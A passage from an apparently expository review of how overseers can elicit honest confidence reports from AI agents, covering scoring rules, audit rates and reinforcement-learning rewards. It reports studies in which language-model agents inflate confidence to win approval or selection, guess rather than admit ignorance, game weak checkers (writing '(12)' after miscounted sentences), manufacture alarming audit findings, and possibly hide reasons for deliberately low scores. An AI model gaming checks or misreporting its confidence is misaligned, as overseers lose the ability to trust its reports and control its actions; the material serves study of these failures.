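They also prove that reports stay truthful only if the overseer ignores them. Suppose the approval probability rises from 0 to 1 as the report goes from 0.5 to 1, and divide that range of reports into 500 steps of 0.001. At least one step raises the probability by 0.002 or more, which is worth at least 0.000005 of the accuracy weight. Exaggerating by 0.001 loses only 0.000001 of that weight, so an agent whose belief is at the bottom of that step gains by reporting the top. The same argument applies to any smaller total rise if the steps are small enough.

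So the overseer causes the exaggeration itself, by using the reports for the purpose it wanted them for.

### Raising the bar to 0.95

Lovén and Tarkoma's remedy is to allow for the exaggeration when setting the bar. The right bar is the report at which an agent with the break-even belief would lose exactly as much accuracy as approval is worth. Under the Brier score it solves

(bar − 0.9)² = γ/β = 0.0025,

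which gives 0.95.

| Belief | Loss from claiming 0.95 | Value of approval | Best report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.80 | Query |
| 0.89 | 0.0036 | 0.0025 | 0.89 | Query |
| 0.92 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | Acts alone |
| 0.97 | none needed | 0.0025 | 0.97 | Acts alone |

Losses and values are expressed as fractions of the accuracy weight. Every agent with a belief between 0.9 and 0.95 reports 0.95. Agents with a belief below 0.9 report it truthfully, because they would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from permission to act. The overseer still gets its full 0.55 per task, even though half of the agents that act alone have exaggerated.

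The method works with any strictly proper score. The position of the bar depends on which score is used but not on how common each belief is, so the overseer can set the bar without knowing anything about the mix of tasks. The repayment on a standard loan, by contrast, depends on the whole distribution of incomes.

A developer that controls training can also make accuracy more important or approval less attractive. Either change moves the bar towards 0.9 and reduces the exaggeration, without changing which agents get approval.

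### When approval is worth too much

Reports cannot exceed 1. An agent with a belief of 0.9 that reports 1 loses (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 of the accuracy weight. If approval is worth more than that, no approval threshold can exclude every agent with a belief below 0.9. With a query fee of 0.5, the overseer needs an accuracy weight of at least 50 to exclude them all.

Suppose the weight is only 12.5, which makes approval worth 0.04. Even if the overseer approves only reports of 1, every agent with a belief above 0.8 will claim to be certain. The overseer then averages 0.5, no better than if it answered a query on every task.

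The overseer can do better by making approval less valuable. If it approves a claim of certainty only a quarter of the time, the chance of approval is worth 0.01 to the agent, and only agents with beliefs above 0.9 make the claim. The overseer's average rises to 0.5125. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this is the best rule among those that exclude all agents below 0.9, but leave open whether a more permissive rule could beat it. One does in the running example, where approving 56% of the claims lets in agents with beliefs down to 0.85 and gives the overseer about 0.521.

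Another option is the *log score*, which rewards the agent with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. An agent that claims certainty and is wrong receives an unlimited penalty, so a working bar always exists. If approval were worth 0.04 times the weight on the log score, the bar would be at about 0.96. But a training process that limits or rescales rewards couldn't impose an unlimited penalty.

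### How gradual approval can be

With a fixed bar of 0.95, the overseer refuses permission at a report of 0.949 and grants it at 0.951. An overseer might prefer the chance of approval to rise gradually with the report, and this loses nothing if the rise is steep enough. Lovén and Tarkoma call the minimum steepness the *critical slope*. Under the Brier score, it is 2 divided by the distance from the break-even belief to the bar, here 2/0.05 = 40. With this slope, the chance of approval starts rising at a report of 0.925 and reaches 100% at 0.95, increasing by 40 percentage points for each extra percentage point of reported confidence.

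A gentler slope fails for an agent whose belief is just above 0.9. The overseer wants to approve this agent, so the agent must find it worthwhile to raise its report all the way to 0.95. Near 0.95, the agent loses 2 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0001 of the accuracy weight by exaggerating another 0.001. At a slope of 40, this raises its chance of approval by 0.04, which is worth 0.04 × 0.0025 = 0.0001, just enough to offset the loss. On a gentler slope, the agent stops before 0.95 and has only a partial chance of approval.

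The agents that stop early are close to the break-even belief, so the overseer loses little. If the slope can't exceed 30, the overseer can keep its loss below 0.0002 per task with a rule that approves an agent with a belief of 0.91 about 86% of the time. At a slope of 20, the overseer loses about 0.0018 with the same kind of rule. For slopes just below the critical one, the loss grows with the cube of the distance from the critical slope.

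In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Lovén and Tarkoma recommended sharp thresholds as the way to preserve honest reporting. The revised version shows that a threshold needn't be sharp, and that reports just above the break-even belief are inflated even with a sharp threshold.

### Right decisions from wrong numbers

The inflation doesn't hurt an overseer that uses the reports only to choose between approval and a query, but it misleads anyone who needs the number itself. With the bar at 0.95, the agents that report exactly 0.95 have an average belief of 0.925, so 7.5% of their actions are wrong, not the 5% their reports imply. An insurer that relied on the reports would charge a third too little to cover these errors. Lovén and Tarkoma also mention a clinician who reads a triage score, and a pool of forecasts, where averaging doesn't help because all the errors go in the same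 direction.

Nobody can recover an agent's true confidence from its report, even if they know the rule. A report of 0.95 may come from an agent whose confidence is 0.91 or 0.94.

Boutilier's deduction would make the confidence reports honest again. But Lovén and Tarkoma prove that it wouldn't improve the decisions where a working bar exists, so in that case it is worth the trouble only if somebody else uses the reports.

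If approval is valuable only because of the query fee, the overseer can make the deduction by dropping the fee, and the score will still discourage false confidence. The earlier audit rule with a bonus of 0.5, a penalty of 4.5 and no fee works the same way. It is a proper scoring rule with only two reports, and the agent reports "above 0.9" by acting and "below 0.9" by asking.

### A known stake, a visible outcome and a single decision

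To place the bar, the overseer must know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, and it may know this only roughly for a trained model. The decisions aren't very sensitive to errors in this estimate. If the bar is at 0.95 and approval is actually worth 0.0049 of the accuracy weight, agents with beliefs down to 0.88 get through, and the overseer loses only about 0.002 per task. If approval is worth 0.0009 instead, agents with beliefs between 0.9 and 0.92 make unnecessary queries, and the loss is the same.

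The overseer can detect such a mistake from the reports. Agents below the actual cut-off tell the truth and those just above it all report 0.95, so no reports should fall between 0.9 and 0.95. If the gap starts at 0.88 instead, the overseer has underestimated the value of approval and should raise the bar. But an agent that expected this adjustment might disguise the gap, which the model doesn't cover.

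The overseer also has to find out whether the intended action was right, even when a query replaced it. In the running example, a query reveals the right action, so the agent only has to state its intention first. When the agent acts without a query, the overseer needs an audit. Auditing one in ten of these actions and multiplying the score by ten leaves the average incentive unchanged. But with an accuracy weight of 200, an agent that reports 0.95 and is wrong then loses about 1,800 when audited, which brings back all the problems of rare, heavy penalties.

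Sometimes nobody can learn what would have happened under the option not taken. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but gives solar only a 1/3 chance. The expert is paid for improving the forecast of whichever option the company picks. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no correction. By claiming that wind is hopeless, the expert gets the company to pick solar and is paid for correcting the solar forecast.

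Chen and colleagues' solution is a *completely mixed* decision rule, which gives every option some chance of being chosen, however small. The company divides the expert's score by the probability of choosing the option it took, so the expert's average score is the same as if both results were visible. They compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who can grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and the ones less likely to be graded count for more.

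This honesty requires the company to choose the worse option occasionally. In the running example, an overseer that took the less suitable option 1% of the time would lose about 0.009 per task, mostly because it would let some very doubtful agents act. If the company needs only a recommendation, it can avoid the randomness by paying the expert so that both profit from the same choice.

Completely mixed rules keep an expert honest only if the expert doesn't care which option the company picks, so they wouldn't be enough for an agent that values approval. If reporting higher confidence raised its chance of approval from 1% to 99%, the agent would still exaggerate. The overseer would also have to deduct the agent's stake in approval.

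Arghal and colleagues study a setting with no score, where the user sees the result only after handing over the task. Their agent faces two tasks in a row, and they prove that honest reporting isn't an equilibrium on either. If the user expected honesty, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without hurting its reputation for honesty. The agent can also have a reason to understate its confidence, because a task it never gets can't expose it. This happens only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest.

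Lovén and Tarkoma's agent reports only once. They suggest that an overseer in a longer relationship could threaten to withdraw approval from agents that exaggerate, making approval less valuable and exaggeration less tempting. But carrying out this threat would take a lot of data, because the number of outcomes needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size. An exaggeration of 0.05 takes roughly 400 outcomes to detect, and one of 0.01 takes about 10,000.

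## Language-model agents that exaggerate to be selected

An overseer that judges one agent at a time can raise its threshold to allow for exaggeration. That is harder when several agents compete for a fixed number of places, because the threshold each agent must meet then depends on what its rivals report. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang, Xu and Wu measured how much language models exaggerate in this position and designed payments to stop the exaggeration.

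### Six agents and two places

Six agents work on each task: two copies each of the small open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and two of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent produces a piece of work, such as a set of web documents, and states the probability that the work is relevant. A coordinating program then selects the two agents with the highest stated confidence.

One task uses 200 search queries from *AgentWebBench* (2026), a benchmark in which each agent manages one website. The other uses 50 faults in a PostgreSQL database and extends a task from *MultiAgentBench* (2025), where agents work out why a database is slow. Specialist agents run their own tests, exchange findings in two rounds and compete to have their diagnosis passed on.

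To isolate the effect of incentives, Zhou and colleagues recorded each agent's work and confidence on the web task and kept both fixed. They then asked the same model for its confidence again under three descriptions of its payoff, collecting 1,200 reports under each.

| Payoff described to the model | Average change in confidence, compared with neutral | Agents below the selection line that crossed it | Average distance from the first answer |
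|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0% | 0.185 |
| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% | 0.387 |
| Benefit from selection plus a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% | 0.225 |

The selection line here must be the one set by the original answers, since only two agents can win places. If nearly every agent crosses it, the line rises and the coordinator learns little from the ranking. The first answer is a rough proxy for the agent's belief, which nobody can observe directly. It is rough because simply asking again moved answers by 0.185 on average, though never across the line.

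Arghal and colleagues also found exaggeration when their model had to judge its own chances on mathematics questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 when they asked it directly and by 0.192 when a user's decision to hand over the task depended on its answer. Its confidence also became less informative, as the gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers shrank from 0.285 to 0.139.

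### Why the Brier score falls short

Under the Brier score, an agent still loses only the square of its exaggeration, times the weight η on the score. If it has to overstate its belief by d to win a place worth b, it gains by doing so whenever

b > ηd².

As with approval, no finite weight removes the temptation for agents close enough to the line. In the experiment, b and η were both 1, so any exaggeration that won a place was profitable. Yet nearly half of the eligible agents stayed below the line. When the models got a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report, 75.3% crossed, and the average distance between report and belief rose from 0.225 to 0.325. A program that always picked the best-paying report reached 0.354. The unaided models were therefore more honest than their incentives, probably because they hadn't worked out what would pay. (The models with the tool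 also saw their rivals' reports, which may explain part of the difference.)

Better calibration doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. DeepSeek's beliefs were by far the most accurate of the three models', but the program that picked the reports with the highest reward distorted them by 0.668 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the Qwen models. An agent that correctly judges its documents to be irrelevant probably has to exaggerate more to be selected. In another test, the agents improved their beliefs through discussion, but the program still distorted them by 0.221.

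### Cancelling the benefit and charging for the place

The simplest repair keeps the Brier score and applies Boutilier's deduction to the benefit of being selected. Zhou and colleagues call this *compensated proper scoring*.

The paper's own rule, *audited pivot scoring*, adds a charge and a credit. The charge is the loss an agent causes the others by taking a place, measured by their reported confidence. A selected agent receives the credit, equal to the value of its place, if its work turns out to be relevant.

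In the web task, first place was worth 1 and second place about 0.63. Suppose an agent's two strongest rivals report 0.8 and 0.5. Without the agent, they would take both places and contribute 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.5 = 1.115. If the agent reports 0.6, it takes second place and the rivals contribute only 0.8, so it pays a charge of 0.315. With a belief of p, it can expect a credit of 0.63p. Taking the place therefore brings it

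0.63p − 0.315 = 0.63(p − 0.5),

which is positive only if its belief is higher than the 0.5 reported by the rival it displaces. An agent with a belief of 0.4 would lose 0.063.

The charge and credit give the agent an incentive to seek the right place, but they don't determine exactly what it reports. In one case without the Brier score, an agent with a belief of 0.165 did equally well with any report from 0.01 to 0.36. Adding the Brier score makes the agent's actual belief its single best report.

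Both rules make honesty optimal, but audited pivot scoring penalizes small exaggerations more. An agent 0.01 below the line that exaggerates to cross it loses 0.0001 under compensated proper scoring and 0.0064 under audited pivot scoring, which adds a loss of 0.63 × 0.01. The larger loss matters for an agent that estimates its payoffs imperfectly.

### Paying only when there is an audit

The overseer has to audit an agent's work to find out whether it was relevant. It can audit each agent at random, whether or not the agent won a place, and divide the Brier score and the credit by the audit probability. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of being audited then receives ten times the usual amount if it is audited and none of it otherwise.

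An agent that has a belief of 0.6 and reports 0.6 gets a Brier score of 0.84 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, or 0.76 on average. The variance of its payment is the average squared score divided by the audit probability, minus 0.76².

| Audit probability | Payment if audited and right | Payment if audited and wrong | Average payment | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
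| 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.13 | 0.76 | 1.38 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 0.76 | 5.29 |
| 0.01 | 84 | 64 | 0.76 | 58.1 |

An agent that maximizes its average payoff has the same best report in every row. But at low audit rates, its payoff on a given task depends mostly on whether that task was audited.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, cutting the audit rate from 100% to 10% multiplied the variance by 15.4 on the web task and 30.1 on the database task. These increases are smaller than those in the table, probably because the credit for relevant work makes payments vary a good deal even when every agent is audited. At the 10% rate, more than half of the tasks had no audit, as expected with six agents, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53.

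The overseer can avoid part of the variance by paying the constant 1 in the Brier score to everyone and dividing only the squared error by the audit probability. The average payment in the example stays at 0.76, but the variance at a 10% audit rate falls from 5.29 to 0.61.

The audit probability must not depend on the report, or the agent can choose its report to avoid audits. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. An audit changes one part and checks whether the answer changes. The model loses the squared error only if there is an audit. When the overseer concentrated its audits on the parts the model called important, a simulated calculating agent denied the influence of 36.9% of the parts. Spreading a tenth of the audit budget evenly across the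 parts, whatever the agent reported, made about 98% of its reports truthful.

### Comparing the two compensated rules

Zhou and colleagues tested both rules on the web task with models that had the payoff tool. The tool listed the expected payoff of each report but didn't mark the best one, and the model made the final choice.

| Measure | Brier score without compensation | Compensated proper scoring | Audited pivot scoring |
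|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between report and belief | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Eligible agents that crossed the line | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Average squared error of the reports | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Queries with the same selection as honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Reports that were the best-paying choice | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

Compensating for the benefit made by far the largest difference. Of the two compensated rules, the simpler one kept reports closer to beliefs and produced the right selection more often. Audited pivot scoring had slightly fewer crossings and a lower squared error, but the lower error isn't evidence of greater honesty. Honest reports would have had an error of about 0.414, so the models seem to have departed from their beliefs in ways that happened to make their reports more accurate.

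The extra charge and credit helped more when payoff estimates were unreliable. With random errors added to the estimates, a program choosing the reports changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under compensated proper scoring and 11.2% under audited pivot scoring. Compensated proper scoring did as well only when the weight on the Brier score was about eight times higher, which multiplies by 64 the variance that audits add to the score payments.

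Both rules are sensitive to errors in the deduction, but compensated proper scoring is more so. If the overseer deducts 1 when selection is worth 1.05, an agent can profitably exaggerate by up to about 0.22 to win a place under that rule. Under audited pivot scoring, the limit for an agent competing for second place is about 0.07. In tests with an exact deduction, the selection matched the honest one 100% of the time under both rules. With a 5% error, it matched about 15% of the time under compensated proper scoring and 46.5% under audited pivot scoring.

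The platform sets the benefit of being selected in these experiments, so it can know the exact amount. It couldn't know exactly how strongly training had made an agent prefer being selected, or how much advertising income selection brings to the agent's owner.

### Payoffs that the model has to work out

No unaided model reported under either compensated rule. On the database task, a program chose all the reports. Switching the program from the uncompensated Brier score to audited pivot scoring raised the success rate of the two selected diagnoses from 62.7% to 90.7%. This confirms that honest reports lead to better selections, but it does not test whether a language model would report honestly.

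The payoff tool may be important because Arghal and colleagues' model estimated payoffs poorly, even though it chose the report with the higher estimated payoff 95% of the time. When the user was certain to accept a confident report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average.

Zhang and colleagues gave five language models a menu of possible reports, with either the expected payoffs listed or only a description of the audit rule. With the payoffs listed, the models nearly always chose the false report under the rule that rewarded it and the true one under the rule that rewarded truth. With only the description, they chose the true report much less often. An incentive-compatible rule may therefore fail because the agent doesn't identify the true report as the one with the highest expected payoff.

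Prompts can also change behaviour without the model weighing the payoffs. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told language models that a right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t. Across 12 versions of small open models, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. But with that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Stronger models may respond better, since Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier study abstained more as t rose.

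Some of the 0.218 rise in confidence may likewise be a reaction to the mention of selection, regardless of how much the model stood to gain from it. Zhou and colleagues could have checked this by varying the size of the benefit, but their test of unaided models used only one size.

Experiencing a loss doesn't necessarily teach a model more than reading about it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four older language models write product listings in a simulated market where false claims led to complaints, a lower rating and fewer sales (*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*). These losses alone barely reduced the false claims. With a prompt that explained in every round how false claims led to lost sales, about half of the claims the models added were still false. The share fell to between 6% and 31% when, after each drop in the rating, a program added a short instruction to the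 prompt to reconsider recent changes. Since the models' weights never changed, the false claims returned when the program removed the instruction after the rating recovered.

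## Language models trained with rewards that penalise doubt

Training changes the model itself, unlike a prompt, which affects the model only while it is in place. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scores penalise doubt, the model may learn to express less of it, even if nobody tells it about the penalty.

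### No credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under this scoring, admitting ignorance is never the best response, whatever the model believes. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

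This grading is an extreme case of a query fee. A model that admits ignorance loses the point it would get for a right answer, so f = 1. A wrong answer loses the same point, so F = 1. The grader checks every answer, so a = 1. The cut-off, 1 − f/(aF), is therefore 0, and the agent should always guess.

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. One admits ignorance on the remaining 40 and scores 60, while the other guesses, gets four more right and scores 64. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth marked answers on a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" could still score less than a fair answer containing false statements.

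They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9. A wrong answer then scores 1/(1 − t) points less than a right one, so the model's cut-off for answering is exactly t. With a threshold of 0.5, the guesser's score falls to 28, while the candid model still scores 60.

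Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions so that a single model can score best at every threshold. If the threshold were hidden, a cautious model would score best under some penalties and a bolder one under others. They also want the change in mainstream tests, because a separate test of honesty has little effect if developers compete on tests that reward guessing. But stating a threshold doesn't ensure that a model will follow it, as Moon's experiments with small models showed.

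### Adding a score for confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model under two reward rules. The 20,000 training questions came with background paragraphs, but the researchers had sometimes removed one or both of those needed for the answer. Under the ordinary rule, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Under the other, the model also stated its confidence in its answer, and the reward was that 1 or 0 minus the squared difference between it and the stated confidence, as in the Brier score.

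A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 under the second rule, and a wrong one earns −0.81. If a model honestly reports a belief of p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The log score always allows a workable approval threshold, but here it can favour deliberately wrong answers. A model that is half sure of its answer and says so would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

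The table shows results on the training task and the average over six kinds of question the models hadn't trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, unseen tasks | Calibration error, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
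| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary rule | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rule with confidence score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary rule worsened calibration on unseen tasks. It appears to have improved calibration on the training task, but probably only because the answers got better. On both kinds of task, the trained model's accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if it claimed to be certain of every answer. For the untrained model, the sum is about 93%.

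The ordinary rule neither rewarded nor penalised stated confidence, which the model gave only in the tests afterwards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how training can change traits that it doesn't directly reward. In its simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and less common if they tended to accompany bad ones. If a model's confident attempts are right more often than its hesitant ones, training for accuracy alone could make it sound more confident.

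Changing the reward improved calibration much more than asking the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues had the ordinary model analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence score had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis, but on unseen tasks it could still express high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

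In this experiment, the model's stated confidence affected only its score. If the overseer also used that confidence to decide which actions to query, the model would gain by exaggerating it near the threshold, as the theory of approval predicts.

### Learning when to ask

Berant and colleagues found that models did not respond properly to a penalty for asking a question when it was only stated in the prompt, even if the models reasoned step by step first. Their assistant learned to do so only through training.

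Their training method had to account for lucky guesses. A simulated user asks an ambiguous question, such as one that could refer to either a book or its film version. An assistant that guesses the right meaning avoids the penalty for asking a clarifying question, so its conversation scores higher than one in which it asked. Training on the highest-scoring conversations would therefore teach it to guess. Berant and colleagues instead averaged the rewards for each sequence of actions over many conversations and several meanings of the question. They then trained the assistant on good examples of the sequence with the highest average.

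Other researchers reward useful questions directly. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed important details from questions and listed them. The assistant loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking about something not on the list. A question about some of the missing details earns 0.8, and a question about all of them earns 1. Rewarding partial coverage almost as much as full coverage could encourage unnecessary questions. If two details are missing and the rewards for successive questions add up, asking about them separately earns 1.6, while asking about both at once earns 1.

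*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated household robot trained to fetch objects from vague descriptions. If somebody wants "the cup" and there are several, the robot should find out which one with as few questions as possible. The robot beat the alternatives by 40.3% in unfamiliar rooms and 19.1% on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers rewarded only progress on the task, and not asking the right questions, it did little better than chance.

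*Asking What Matters* (2026) uses a reward that favours questions that affect the success of a programming task and that the user can answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way resolved as many incompletely described software problems as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions.

In both Zhao and colleagues' training and the robot's, the grader had a list of the missing information, so it could distinguish necessary questions from needless ones. An overseer in ordinary use has no such list and may know less than the agent about what is missing. These results show that models can learn to judge well when to ask, but they don't test whether a model would admit a doubt that only it could detect.

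### A separate reward for confessions

OpenAI has tried to keep a model's admissions from affecting its reward for the task. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method in which the model first gives its answer and then, when asked, writes a separate report on it. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and describes any uncertainties. A second reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer.

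A model that cheats on a test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn a second reward for admitting it. This goes much further than halving the penalty for an admitted error, which still left the agent in the earlier example better off keeping quiet.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, that share would be about 9%. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confess to confusion, such as when the model didn't notice its mistake.

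Training could also teach a model to deceive whatever judges its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be easier than deceiving the judge. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so it does better to cheat. It might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a false report. But if it admits the cheating, it can point to the exact trick it used, which should convince the judge more than half the time.

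In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences with exact word counts, using the same weak judge for its answers and its confessions. The judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge detected fewer and fewer of its failures. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the failures.

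This argument is weaker for doubt than for cheating, because a model can point to a trick in its code but can offer little evidence that it was only 60% sure. The judge rewards reports that cover the uncertainties well, so a model might also list doubts it never had. Barak and colleagues found an apparent drop in confessions on a test in which a high score would have prevented the model's deployment. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without explaining that it wanted to avoid the high score.

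A confession also can't replace a query, because it comes after the model has acted. The overseer could still use it to choose which actions to audit while their effects are reversible. But if errors found in those audits lowered the reward for the original task, the model would again have a reason not to confess.

### Audits that never appear in the sample

Training responds only to audits that take place, so rare audits may have no effect. If the overseer audits 1% of episodes, a sample of 100 episodes has about a 37% chance of containing no audit (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

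Penalties are rarer still. In the version of the running example with a query fee of 0.5, a 1% audit rate and a penalty of 500, a calculating agent with a belief of 0.6 will ask, because acting alone has an expected penalty of 2. But an action at that belief is both wrong and audited only 0.4% of the time, so there is a 67% chance that 100 such actions lead to no penalty. In that case, each action earns twice as much as a query.

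Larger samples help. Among 10,000 actions of this kind, about 40 would bring a penalty. But a developer with plenty of training data may still have few examples of the riskiest actions, such as deleting customer records.

The model may also stop asking before the first penalty arrives. In the simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, when no sampled action displays a trait, the trait can't become more or less common, even if it would bring a higher reward. If none of the model's attempts contains a question, a later penalty can discourage a particular action but can't strengthen the habit of asking. A developer could preserve the habit by prompting the model to ask in some of its attempts.

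When the right answers are known, the developer can check every answer during training, as Damani and colleagues did, instead of relying on rare audits. This approach depends on the model behaving the same way after deployment, when most of its actions go unchecked.

### Large penalties after rescaling

Training programs that rescale rewards within each group of attempts limit the effect of large penalties. With this rescaling, a rule that would work on an agent that calculates its best option can even teach a language model the opposite of what was intended.

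Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, each time with a belief of 0.6 that it is right. It asks in four of the attempts, at a fee of 0.5, and acts alone in the other four, each of which has a 40% chance of being wrong. Under all three rules below, the expected penalty for an error is 5.

| Audit probability | Penalty | Average advantage of acting over asking, raw rewards | The same after rescaling |
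|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 50 | −1.5 | +1.6 |
| 1% | 500 | −1.5 | +2.0 |

With the raw rewards, the model learns to ask under all three rules, but after rescaling it does so only under the certain audit. Under the other two rules, most groups contain no penalty, and rescaling turns the fee of 0.5 into an advantage of 2 for acting. When one attempt in a group is penalised, acting scores only about 0.75 below asking, however large the penalty was. Becker's approach of replacing frequent audits with heavy penalties therefore fails under this kind of training. The developer can make it work again by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation, although rare penalties will then make individual training steps very erratic.

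A minimum reward causes a similar problem. If the reward cannot fall below −10, a penalty of 50 lowers it by only 11. With a 10% audit rate, the agent's cut-off drops from 0.9 to about 0.55.

A model trained by comparing its attempts learns nothing when they all get the same reward. In an experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a checker assessed only whether the model's final decision was right. The model soon got every decision right, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps, although its explanations still needed work. The same would happen with a query rule if every attempt acted alone and none was audited.

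### A model that stops doubting

An agent that wants to avoid the penalty for queries can notice its doubts and hide them. A model that has no doubts can earn the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't determine which kind of model training will produce.

Damani and colleagues found some evidence of each. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance on the training task, scoring 0.50. But the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answers scored 0.72, so it still had some information about its errors that it didn't report. After similar training on mathematics, those probabilities scored only 0.52.

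An incentive-compatible rule gets an agent to report its confidence honestly but does not correct overconfidence, which needs a different remedy. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on some kind of task but believes it is right 95% of the time. Under such a rule it will honestly report 0.95 and act alone, and the overseer will average −1 per task instead of the 0.5 a query would give.

Scoring reports against outcomes during training can correct both problems, because the penalty depends on the gap between the report and the result, whatever caused it. Training has this advantage over a one-off contract, which can make a calculating player report its belief but doesn't make the belief more accurate. The correction is most reliable on tasks like those in training. The calibration error was 0.03 on the training task but 0.21 on unseen tasks.

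### Checkers that training can fool

An overseer can adjust the penalty to allow for a checker's random mistakes. But a checker's mistakes usually follow a pattern, and a model can learn during training to make the kinds of error the checker misses. Four of the ten benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey use language models as graders, and these graders may occasionally accept a confident wrong answer.

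To measure this effect, Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task with an exact answer. Rules govern whether an AI agent may use a tool, and a model has to explain each decision by citing the facts that determined it. A program can work out the correct facts from the rules. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with various flawed checkers and used this program to track its real performance.

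One lenient checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so citing irrelevant facts was not penalised. The model learned to cite nearly everything. In one case, it named eight facts when three had determined the decision. Its score from the lenient checker reached 0.940, while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact checker raised the true quality to 0.871.

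The lenient checker did harm in all ten repetitions with other models and settings, although the amount varied and the effect was statistically clear in only seven. Random errors mostly slowed learning. A language model acting as judge, though imperfect, did no harm in this task.

Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict the kind of damage by testing each checker before training. They gave it pairs of explanations whose quality they knew and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The lenient checker did so 21% of the time, and the checker that looked only at decisions did so 50% of the time. An overseer could test a judge of confidence reports or confessions in the same way, using a test set that includes some reports listing every conceivable doubt.

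Training can also teach an auditing model to overstate what it has found. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained language models to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the reward was a simple score for each investigation, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to fool. Rosu and Wang also had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms rare.

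The earlier scheme that rewards a review team with 10 for every error it finds would carry the same risk with an AI auditor. Honest agents would be penalised for invented errors, which would push them to make needless queries. The overseer would have to reward the auditor only for errors that somebody could confirm.

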